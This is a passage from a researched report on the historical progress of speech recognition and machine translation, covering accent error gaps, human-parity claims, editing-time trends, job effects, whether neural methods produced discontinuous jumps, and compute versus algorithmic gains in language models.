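The best recogniser made more than twice as many errors with Scottish speakers as with Australian ones. Error rates also depended on how the recordings were divided. OpenAI's Whisper averaged 10.7% when people had divided them into segments and 42.9% when a program cut them every 30 seconds. Beck and colleagues did not measure how accurately people transcribe these calls, so their results cannot show which accents machines transcribe as accurately as people do.

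Other tests found larger differences. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that recognisers with error rates of 2% to 3% on clear LibriSpeech recordings had error rates of about 38% on Nepali-accented English, although the two figures were scored differently. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average error rates as low as 12% to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers, but above 25% for many systems with West and North African speakers. Most systems got over 40% of the words wrong in recordings of African names, numbers and spoken banking commands, which are often the words that matter most to a caller. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that one commercial service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients in home healthcare visits in the United States.

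Whether such gaps are closing matters more for a record of progress. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. For each set, they tracked the gap between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over the recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets. It shrank reliably over time on only two of the eight, and the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose from one system to the next, by as much as 65 points.

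Sixteen systems from different developers are too few to detect a slow improvement, so these results do not prove that the gaps are permanent. Some of the systems also had other aims, such as covering more languages. But the results do not support the idea that all speakers benefit when the best scores improve. As a possible reason, Metzger and colleagues point out that only 12 of the 61 English tests that developers reported for these systems took any account of accents, so a developer could easily miss a loss of accuracy on some accents.

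Noise often does more harm in conversation than in read speech, as *Back to Basics* (2026) found for English and Chinese. Evidence on whether people or machines cope better with noise is mixed. In the study that AlphaGalileo describes, the largest version of Whisper outperformed human listeners in noisy conditions. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), 29 people hired online generally did better than Whisper and Google's recogniser on degraded recordings of car number plates. The task may have put the machines at a disadvantage, because they are good at using context and a number plate gives none from which to guess a missing character. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that people caught 80% of the key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, while machine error rates exceeded 80% in heavy noise. It had only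 nine volunteer listeners and took some of its human results from older studies. When speakers overlapped, separating the voices with another program first helped the machine considerably.

### The Chinese–English parity claim and its re-tests

Microsoft made a similar claim of human parity for Chinese-to-English news translation in March 2018. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan, Aue and colleagues, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of machine and human translations. Bilingual raters scored translations of single sentences from the WMT 2017 news test against the Chinese source. They rated the output of Microsoft's system about as highly as new translations by professionals, and higher than translations by non-professionals that the company had collected online.

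Under this definition, a weak test makes parity easier to reach. A small sample or careless raters can hide a real difference, and the researchers then count the lack of a significant result as parity. Two groups repeated the comparison with different designs later in 2018.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's machine translation and a human translation. The translators judged adequacy with the Chinese text in front of them and fluency from the English alone. Some saw isolated sentences and others whole articles.

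| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 50% | 28% |

The first row is consistent with Microsoft's result, since the difference between 50% and 41% was not statistically significant. When the translators judged whole articles, they reliably preferred the human version. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or product two different names, which someone judging single sentences cannot notice. The translators also preferred the fluency of the human translations, both in single sentences and in whole articles. Microsoft had not asked its raters to judge fluency separately.

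Toral, Castilho and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, examined the test sentences and the judges. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, which made them easier to translate back into English than sentences first written in Chinese. WMT's 2014 test had the same flaw. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did and distinguished human from machine output more clearly.

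The re-tests showed that Microsoft's original design had removed several of the differences between a professional and a machine, not that its measurements were wrong. The same problem affects WMT. In 2019 its raters scored Facebook's English-to-German system above the human reference. But in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark each error in context in entries from the 2020 campaign. The translators clearly preferred the human translations, and they ranked the systems quite differently from WMT's less specialised raters.

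WMT has since moved to longer passages and error marking, and large language models can translate a whole document at once, which removes the weakness that Läubli and colleagues found. A system that beats the reference has still beaten only one translation, perhaps a hurried one. An automatic analysis of the 2026 entries scored corrected machine output higher than translations written from scratch. If human raters confirm this, a person correcting machine output may now be a stronger competitor to a machine than a person working alone.

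### The time translators need to edit

Translated, a translation company based in Rome, measures machine translation by the time professionals take to check and correct each sentence, divided by the number of words in the source. This measure does not require a reference translation. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* is based on more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The Next Web (2023) reported that translators spent about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds by January 2023. The company defines "singularity" as the point at which checking a machine's translation takes no longer than checking a colleague's, which takes about one second per word.

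The company describes the fall as nearly linear, which would bring the time to one second around 2028. If the time instead falls by about 7% each year, it will reach one second around 2032. If one second is the time needed to read a correct translation, the fall should slow as the time approaches that limit. Two values are too few to tell these cases apart, and even if the fall has been linear so far, it may not continue that way.

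The trend also depends on which data Translated included. The company left out sentences that needed no correction and those that took more than ten seconds per word. As systems improve, more sentences should need no correction and fewer should need a complete rewrite, so leaving out both groups probably hides part of the progress. The figures cover only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and exclude large customers, for whom the company has specially adapted systems. Professionals could also choose their translation engine and, according to Translated's *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters*, used one only when it was useful. The times therefore come from work where machine translation was already useful.

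Some of the fall could come from better editing software or from translators getting used to this kind of work. The company considers these effects small, partly because translators' time to check perfect translations stayed stable and final quality barely changed. The company sells the ModernMT engine that most of its translators now use, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

The series is useful because it covers the change from Google's statistical system to its neural one and then, increasingly from 2018, to ModernMT. Translated expected a sudden drop with each new type of system but found none. The 2016 study of corrected lecture translations found that neural output needed about a quarter less editing. If one of the 3.5 seconds is reading time, a quarter off the rest is about 0.6 seconds, or three years of progress at the average rate of 0.2 seconds a year. A drop of that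 size should be visible if everybody changed systems at once.

The company attributes this to translators adopting new systems at different times, which would spread a jump over several years. The improvement may also have been smaller for everyday documents than for lectures, as it was in other tests. Either way, when a new method sharply raises test scores, working speed need not rise as suddenly.

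Raw machine translation still needed a lot of correction in 2022. Translated's quality checks that year found about 50 errors per thousand words in the raw output, 10 after a good translator had revised it, and 5 after a second professional had revised it again.

### Training compute, productivity and jobs

Time to edit reflects the combined effect of every kind of improvement over the years. In a 2024 experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Ali Merali of Yale University tried to isolate the effect of larger models. He had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either unaided or with one of thirteen language models trained with different amounts of compute. For each tenfold increase in training compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and their earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, rose by 16.1%. Less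 skilled translators gained much more speed than highly skilled ones.

If the 12.3% is a cut in the time per task, halving the time takes more than five tenfold increases in training compute, or nearly 200,000 times as much. If training compute grows fourfold each year, as Merali estimates, the time would fall by about 8% a year. This is close to the 7% in Translated's series, but the tasks differ so much that the agreement may be a coincidence.

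Random assignment makes it credible that the models caused the differences in speed. It does not show that compute alone did, because models trained with more compute are often newer and also have better data and training methods. Merali's result is therefore closer to the combined effect of compute and the improvements that came with it. All the models also belonged to one family of methods, so the experiment cannot show how a change of method would affect translators' speed.

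Employment studies measure whether customers still hire human translators, which is a less direct measure of translation quality. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey and Llanos-Paredes compared areas of the United States with different levels of Google Translate use between 2010 and 2023. Where use rose by one percentage point more, translator employment grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimated that the country would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation. Employers never created most of these jobs, so a count of dismissals would miss them. The estimate combines the effects of statistical and neural translation, so it does not show whether the effect changed in 2016.

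Freelance work changed more abruptly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues) studied job advertisements on a large online platform. Demand for skills that ChatGPT could replace, including writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% compared with the earlier trend, with the largest drop for jobs lasting one to three weeks. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, although people who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

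The fall in freelance demand is the closest thing to a jump in these records, but translation quality did not make a comparable jump at the same time. Good neural translation had been free online for six years, and WMT's organisers still considered language models "not quite there yet" in 2023. ChatGPT was easy to use, could adjust tone and format on request, and drew the attention of customers who had not considered machine translation before. Demand for translators can therefore fall suddenly when customers change their habits, even if the systems have improved gradually.

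## Did the changes of method produce sudden jumps?

Neural translation systems went from losing to winning on public tests within about a year. Whether such a change is a jump depends on how fast scores in the same series were rising before. A gain of three BLEU points equals nine years of progress at a third of a point a year, but only a year and a half at two points a year.

### Counting a jump in years of progress

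AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, turned this comparison into a measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls progress discontinuous when it arrives well before the earlier trend implied, and gives the size of the jump as the number of years by which it is early:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier gain per year − years since the last value

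If a series stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump robust only if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new value is clearly outside any plausible continuation of it. The researcher has to judge whether the trend was that regular and choose the earlier rate.

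The group examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, ship sizes and the power of explosives. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a robust jump of over a hundred years. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps, so they treat these shares as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The ratings of the best chess programs had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

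AlexNet is the most relevant of their cases. In the yearly ImageNet competition, where programs label photographs, the best entry of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Every entry in 2011 still had an error rate of at least 25%, and AlexNet's in 2012 was 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless found no jump of more than ten years' progress, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

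A rough calculation shows why. If the best entry of 2011 had an error rate close to 25%, the rate had fallen by about 3 points in a year. At that pace, AlexNet's drop of almost 9 points would have taken just under three years. It took one, so AlexNet came about two years early. But that pace is based on only two competitions. All of AlexNet's competitors in 2012 were still at 25% or worse, so without AlexNet the best error rate would have fallen by at most 1.6 points a year since 2010. Against that slower trend, AlexNet was at least five years ahead. By this second calculation there is still no ten-year jump, but the jump is more than twice as large.

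### Neural translation in 2016

For translation, the best series comes from a chart that Sennrich showed in 2016, which gives BLEU scores for English to German on WMT's 2013 test. The statistical scores all came from the University of Edinburgh, which entered a phrase-based system and a syntax-based one that also used grammatical structure. The neural scores came from the University of Montreal in 2015 and Edinburgh in 2016. A 2018 version of the chart leaves out the syntax-based line and adds a neural score for 2017 without naming the team.

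| System | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

The phrase-based system gained 1.2 points in three years, or 0.4 a year. In 2016 the neural system was 3.2 points ahead of it, which is eight years of progress at that rate. This is just under AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but other reasonable baselines give very different results:

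| Earlier trend | Gain per year | Neural lead over the trend in 2016 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based, 2013–2015, extended to 2016 | 0.25 | 3.65 | 15 years |
| Phrase-based, 2013–2016 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 8 years |
| Better statistical system each year, 2013–2016 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 4 years |
| Syntax-based, 2013–2016 | 0.90 | 2.6 | 3 years |
| Better statistical system, 2013–2015, extended to 2016 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 2 years |

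The last row is closest to AI Impacts' procedure, because it compares the new score with the best earlier ones and uses only what was known before 2016. The eight-year figure depends on leaving out Edinburgh's own better statistical system. It is also sensitive to small errors in the two phrase-based scores that set the trend. If each were off by 0.3 points, the jump could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 years.

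A longer baseline also shrinks the jump. In another set of slides, Sennrich cites scores on WMT's 2007 test of 14.6 for the best system of 2007 and 23.6 for a system of 2014, a gain of 1.3 points a year. At that rate, the neural system's lead of 2.6 points over the syntax-based system equals about two years of progress. This baseline may be too steep if the later system had learned from the published 2007 test. By contrast, the human ratings collected by Graham and colleagues showed no gain in fluency for this language pair, and measured against a rate of zero, any later improvement is an infinite jump.

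The scale makes much less difference here. Measuring progress as percentage changes in BLEU instead of points reduces the eight years to seven, and measuring it as percentage cuts in the distance to a perfect score leaves them at eight. The scores cover such a narrow range that all three scales are nearly proportional.

The choice of test matters more. Edinburgh's neural system led its phrase-based one by 5.8 points on the 2016 test, compared with 3.2 points on the 2013 test. At 0.4 points a year, the larger lead would equal more than 14 years of progress. Scores were higher on the newer test, so comparing percentage gains is fairer, and that gives a jump of about ten years.

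English to German was also the language pair on which the neural system did best. Sennrich lists the 2016 results for all eight translation directions that Edinburgh's neural system entered. This table shows its lead over the best entry labelled as phrase-based, from any team:

| Direction | Neural lead in BLEU points |
|---|---|
| English to German | +5.8 |
| German to English | +3.5 |
| English to Czech | +2.2 |
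| English to Russian | +2.0 |
| English to Romanian | +1.3 |
| Czech to English | +1.0 |
| Russian to English | +0.4 |
| Romanian to English | −1.3 |

The average lead is 1.9 points, a third of the lead for English to German. At 0.4 points a year, a gain of that size would take almost five years. From Romanian to English, the neural system had a lower BLEU score than Edinburgh's phrase-based system, although human judges ranked the neural system higher.

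The size of the advantage also depended on the amount of training text. In the English-to-Spanish experiment that varied the amount of data, the neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words, as Khayrallah (2018) recounts. With all 385.7 million words, the neural system scored 31.1, while a statistical system with an extra language model trained on 2 billion words scored 30.4. A laboratory that had already built such a language model would have gained less than one point by switching to the neural system.

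Human ratings can also be compared, because WMT's raters in 2016 used the 100-point scale that Graham and colleagues had developed, and the two studies cover two of the same translation directions into English. The table below compares the yearly gain in ratings between 2007 and 2012 with the lead that Sennrich reports for Edinburgh's neural system over an anonymous online service in each language pair.

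| Direction and quality | Gain per year, 2007–2012 | Neural lead, 2016 | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, adequacy | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| German to English, fluency | 1.9 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Czech to English, adequacy | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Czech to English, fluency | 4.4 | 14.1 | 3.2 |

These figures are approximate because the raters, texts and systems differ between the two studies. They still show that the change brought three to five years' worth of progress in how natural the English sounded but only about one year's worth in how well it preserved the meaning, which was hardly a jump for someone who needed accurate translations.

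Neural translation was therefore ahead of the earlier trend by most measures, but usually by less than ten years. No calculation with a positive baseline rate gives a jump close to a hundred years, and three or four yearly scores are too few to call any of these jumps robust. Progress also did not become much faster afterwards. On the 2014 test, Transformers without back-translation improved by about 0.6 points a year from 2017 to 2020, the same pace as the better of Edinburgh's statistical systems from 2013 to 2016.

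### Deep networks on Switchboard in 2011

Microsoft's deep network of 2011 barely improved the Switchboard record, lowering the error rate to 16.1% from the 16.4% Cambridge reached in 2002. Error rates had been falling by about 1.5 points a year from 2000 to 2002. If that trend had continued, the record would have reached 16.1% almost nine years earlier.

IBM's 10.4% of 2014 looks like a very large jump when measured against an earlier rate that comes from two results on a test few laboratories were still reporting. Those results differ by 0.3 points over the nine years from 2002 to 2011. At that rate, the further drop of 5.7 points by 2014 equals 171 years of progress. Three years had passed, so the jump would be 168 years, large enough to pass AI Impacts' higher threshold. AI Impacts requires a well-formed earlier trend in order to exclude such cases.

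Microsoft's controlled comparison, in which the network cut the older recogniser's error rate by 7.5 points, gives steadier figures. This table converts that difference into years, using the average pace of the best Switchboard results over several periods and taking 15% as the level of the plateau:

| Period used for the earlier rate | Measured in percentage points | Measured in relative error |
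|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 2000–2004 | 7 years | 6 years |
| 1995–2011 | 4 years | 6 years |
| 2000–2011, including the plateau | 19 years | 17 years |

The choice of scale again affects the result less than the choice of period. The jump exceeds ten years only if the baseline gives the plateau a lot of weight. These figures also measure the new method's effect on one fairly simple recogniser, not the change in the best error rate.

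On broadcast news, the improvement would have been even harder to notice. IBM's deep network lowered the error rate by 1.3 points, from 18.8% to 17.5%, while the best result in the shared tests had improved by 2.7 points between 1997 and 1998 alone. At that rate, the new method's gain equaled about half a year of progress. This estimate relies on a single year of exceptionally fast progress, so it is no more reliable than the 168-year figure at the other extreme.

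The Switchboard results do show a change of pace. After 2011 the best error rate fell by about 16% a year for six years, and no single result accounts for most of that fall. Grace (2020) observes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a change in the rate of growth is often the more basic event behind an apparent jump. AI Impacts' other cases include clear examples of this. The highest temperature at which a material could carry electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, but shortly after the invention of printing it was doubling every 43 years.

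English-to-German translation improved by several points within a year and then returned to roughly its earlier pace. In speech recognition, by contrast, the Switchboard record hardly moved in 2011 but then improved quickly for years.

### How trend forecasts would have done

A forecaster who extended the trend in Edinburgh's phrase-based scores from 2016 would have predicted 21.9 BLEU for 2017. The neural system scored 26.0, so the forecast would have been too low by about 4 points, which equals ten years of phrase-based progress.

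A forecaster who had noticed the neural systems could instead have predicted too large a gain. Neural scores rose by 5.8 points between 2015 and 2016. Another rise of that size would have brought them to 30.5 in 2017, which is 4.5 points above the actual score. Part of the 5.8-point rise was the difference between Montreal's system and Edinburgh's.

Trend forecasts for Switchboard failed in the same two ways. Extrapolating the old trend before the change of method underestimated later progress, and extrapolating the new trend after the change overestimated it.

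A better rule after such a change would have been to start from the new level and apply the long-run pace. For translation, 24.7 plus the 1.3 points a year measured from 2007 to 2014 gives 26.0, exactly the actual figure. For Switchboard, the average pace from 2000 to 2017 gives 3.7% for 2021, closer to the actual 4.3% than the 2.5% implied by the trend since 2011. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and a rule that fits is easy to find when the answers are known. The exact match for translation is also partly luck, given the doubts about the 2007 baseline.

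The rule also helps only once the new method has overtaken the old one. Before that, a longer baseline reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Adding 1.3 points to the 2016 score of Edinburgh's better statistical system gives 23.4 for 2017, which is still 2.6 points too low. The forecaster couldn't have learned from any baseline that a different kind of system was about to take over.

### An abrupt change of winner and a gradual change of design

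Saphra and colleagues conclude that progress is not continuous. In their account, statistical translation grew for a decade and seemed unbeatable until neural translation abruptly displaced it. They argue that a new method can let researchers use much more data and computing, and can change how fast scores improve as data and computing grow. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's description of science, in which long periods of routine work within one framework alternate with revolutions, often after new tools become available. In this case, the new tool was the graphics processor.

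Koehn describes the development that led to the Transformer as "a gradual evolution". Neural networks that predicted the next word from a few previous ones entered WMT as parts of statistical systems in 2011. Recurrent networks, which carry information from earlier words, replaced them. Researchers then used recurrent networks with attention to translate whole sentences, simplified the attention mechanism, and finally removed the recurrent part. Each design kept most of the previous one. Koehn also includes statistical and neural translation in a chart about hype exceeding reality, alongside the Georgetown demonstration of 1954 and the expert systems of the 1980s.

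The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests, because Koehn describes designs and Saphra and colleagues mostly describe which method was dominant. A ranking makes a gradual change look abrupt, since a system whose score rises steadily from two points behind its rival to two points ahead goes from losing to winning. Researchers then abandon the losing method, so the change in what people work on is even sharper than the change in scores.

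Edinburgh's improvements show how several ordinary steps can merge into one large one. Sennrich gives these scores on the 2015 English-to-German test:

| Neural system | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 22.0 | |
| With rare words split into pieces | 22.8 | +0.8 |
| With back-translated text as well | 25.7 | +2.9 |
| Four such networks combined | 26.5 | +0.8 |

The team made all three changes between two annual competitions, so they appeared as a single gain. If it had entered one new version each year, observers would have seen an average gain of 1.5 points a year over three years. Back-translation would still have stood out, since its 2.9 points were more than Edinburgh's phrase-based system had gained in the previous three years. The data therefore support Saphra and colleagues to the extent that one new technique could bring several years of progress, but they don't support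 the stronger idea that the whole change came without any build-up.

There is better evidence that a new method can improve faster as data grow. In the English-to-Spanish experiment, the neural system had the steeper learning curve. A steeper curve would produce a sudden change in which method performed best, even if the amount of text grew smoothly.

### Could people have predicted the change?

Saphra and colleagues think that researchers could have foreseen the end of the statistical era by anticipating methods suited to new hardware. The signs included neural components in statistical systems, the first modern system made entirely of neural networks in 2013, and a competitive entry from Montreal in 2015. In July 2016, after Edinburgh's win, Sennrich predicted that the neural lead would grow and that companies would adopt the method. Google announced its switch later that year.

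These signs indicated the direction of change better than its date or size. Neural systems achieved competitive scores about twenty years before the change of method in speech recognition, but only one year before it in translation. The growing use of graphics processors made neural translation more promising but did not show how many BLEU points a neural system would gain. The learning curves that could have helped estimate that gain came from an experiment published in 2017, after the change.

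Saphra and colleagues are more cautious about a related turning point, writing that in 2005 nobody could have foreseen how academic groups would catch up with the large commercial translation systems, because catching up took the work of many researchers.

Grace's cases suggest that a forecaster can sometimes do better. For decades, passenger ships had crossed the Atlantic a little faster each year. Then, in 1919, an aircraft made the first non-stop flight across it at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Aircraft speeds had improved gradually, but no aircraft could enter the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft had had that range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Someone who followed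 aircraft speed and range separately could have expected a jump once aircraft were both fast enough and able to fly far enough.

Translation had no such entry requirement, so a weak neural system could take part in WMT and receive a low score. If a new method improves smoothly and its results are public throughout, the best score starts to rise faster when the new method overtakes the old one, but it does not jump. Neural translation came closer to a jump because its scores rose quickly between two yearly tests and its developers had few public results before 2015. A forecaster in 2015 had only one neural score on Sennrich's chart, which was not enough to extrapolate a trend.

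### Smooth precursors and smooth impact

A well-known dispute about the future of AI depends on the difference between gradual technical development and gradual effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up again in 2018. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question directly.

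Christiano expects AI systems to gradually become more useful in any given field, reach the human level, and keep improving at a similar pace. Developers compete to build useful systems, so he thinks somebody will normally build and sell a slightly worse version first. He expects larger jumps where people have previously spent little money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, replies that one can always find a precursor to a technology in hindsight, but that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. His examples include the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players although, in his view, it added few new ideas to existing AI technology.

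Scores in translation and speech recognition fit Christiano's expectation fairly well. Companies and governments had funded both fields for decades, many teams competed, and most estimates put the jumps at less than ten years of progress. Translators' editing time also fell without a visible break. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it seems, because he objects to treating established competitive industries as typical. His main concern is a general system that can improve itself, and no speech recogniser or translation system in these records improved itself.

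His point about impact has some support in the translation market, where freelance demand fell suddenly after ChatGPT's release without a matching jump in quality. Impact can also lag behind capability. Yudkowsky notes that flawless machine translation might arrive years before general AI and still leave many barriers to international trade and hiring, because many of them are legal rather than linguistic.

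## How well the two histories predict progress in language models

Forecasters with only a few years of scores for large language models can look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Speech recognition and machine translation are natural candidates because they are language tasks with unusually long records. Today's language models also grew out of both fields, so the comparison is closer than most.

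### What language models inherited

Speech recognisers used language models for decades before anyone built a chatbot around one. IBM's researchers brought the n-gram model with them when they moved from speech to translation in 1988. Translation researchers later made these models very large. Koehn counts the 2014 WMT model, trained on 975.63 billion tokens, among the early large language models.

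The word pieces that language models read and write also come from machine translation. Researchers at Edinburgh split rare words with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in the training text, so common words end up whole and rare words stay in parts. GPT-2 used a vocabulary of 50,257 such pieces.

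The Transformer was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. Most language models keep only the decoder, and Koehn points out that the usual term for them, "decoder-only", reflects this origin.

Some AI safety researchers use a broader reference class. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on Grace's survey of technologies to argue that large jumps are rare in heavily optimised fields. Progress in such fields depends on many subproblems, so a breakthrough in one often does not produce a large jump in overall progress. The paper concedes that this argument may fail if a change of method is large enough to create an entirely new set of subproblems.

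Translation is a partial test of that exception. Neural networks replaced the phrase table, the reordering rules and the separate language model all at once, yet in most cases the 2016 gain equalled less than ten years of earlier progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes sudden, broad improvements in AI methods as rare, but calls the evidence highly limited.

### How much came from compute

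*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from compute and how much from better methods. It uses the scores of 231 language models on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. The scores are perplexities, another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

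They then fitted a formula of this form:

loss = A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the amount of training text and t is the date in years. The factors e^(at) and e^(bt) represent better methods, which get more out of each weight and each word over time. In the fitted formula b is about 0.9, so the text needed for a given loss halves in a little over nine months. The value of a is only about 0.06, so the number of weights needed halves in twelve years. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed halves in a little under nine months. The published median for this halving time is 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

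From 2014 to 2023, this rate would make methods about 22,000 times more efficient, while the compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley shares for pairs of models. They credited 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute, a category that includes longer training texts as well as larger networks:

| Older model | Newer model | Larger network | More text | Better methods |
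|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 49% | 46% | 5% |

Better methods get only 21% of the credit for the step from the LSTM to the Transformer, which is an odd result for the biggest change of design in the period. The share is low because the formula includes the date but not the design, so it assigns methods two years of average progress regardless of what researchers invented in that time.

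Ho and colleagues therefore added a separate term for the Transformer. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain, the number of times more compute an older design would need to match it, at 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold gain equals two years of progress, and the interval runs from about one year to about four. This count is rough because the 8.4-month rate already includes the Transformer's effect, but it suggests that the Transformer advanced language models no more than neural networks had advanced translation.

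The 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found in translation lies above this interval, although the more cautious figure of 42 lies within it.

Forecasters should not assume that a factor such as compute or data accounts for the same share of progress in different fields. Compute could not explain the Transformer's gain in translation, and more transcribed speech accounted for only about a quarter of IBM's progress on Switchboard. Compute is credited with a large share of the progress in language models partly because developers increased it a million-fold.

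The 22,000-fold figure is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They had few models from before 2017, and better methods often arrived together with more compute, which makes their effects hard to separate. They also could not tell whether gains came from methods that use text more efficiently or from better text.

### A possible bias in the estimate

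Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Some have better methods, and this may affect how much text they use. Suppose a laboratory with an excellent method trains on a moderate amount of text because it is already ahead, while a rival with a worse method trains on much more to catch up. Larger training sets would then go with worse methods, so text would look less useful than it is and the formula would overestimate how fast methods improve.

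The bias can also make progress look slower than it is, if the laboratories with the best methods have the most text. In Whitfill's simulation, true progress of 45% a year appears as 16.5% when the correlation between quality of method and amount of text is +0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5.

Whitfill also gives a reason to think that Ho and colleagues overestimated progress. They fitted a β of 0.04, but β was about 0.37 in experiments that kept the method fixed. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, so it could be about nine times too high. Dividing the yearly growth rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold.

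A correction this large is hard to reconcile with the savings that researchers measured directly in translation. Whitfill calls the correction a first-pass estimate because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead. They trained small networks, with at most 29 million weights, and replaced modern components with older ones to measure how much more compute the networks then needed. Most of the modern components individually reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at the smallest scale, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.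 Adding published estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better training text, raised the total to about 76, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

The researchers then trained each design with different amounts of compute and fitted a power law to the avoidable loss. The last column here is calculated from their exponents:

| Design | Exponent | Avoidable loss removed per doubling of compute |
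|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 4.5% |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | 6.0% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 6.2% |

Later improvements to the Transformer hardly changed the slope, but the Transformer's slope is clearly steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with compute. The two power laws imply that it grows by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4, for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

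Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, not far from the 61-fold saving in translation. At 2023 compute levels, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the changes since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between network size and training text, both of which bring larger gains at larger scale.

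In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger networks. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and training text should grow in step, with about 20 tokens for each weight. Ellis and Morgan had reached a similar conclusion for speech recognisers in 1999, with about 25 slices of sound for each weight. The two numbers are close by coincidence, since a slice of sound and a token are different units. But anyone who knew the speech result would have had a reason to doubt the 2020 advice.

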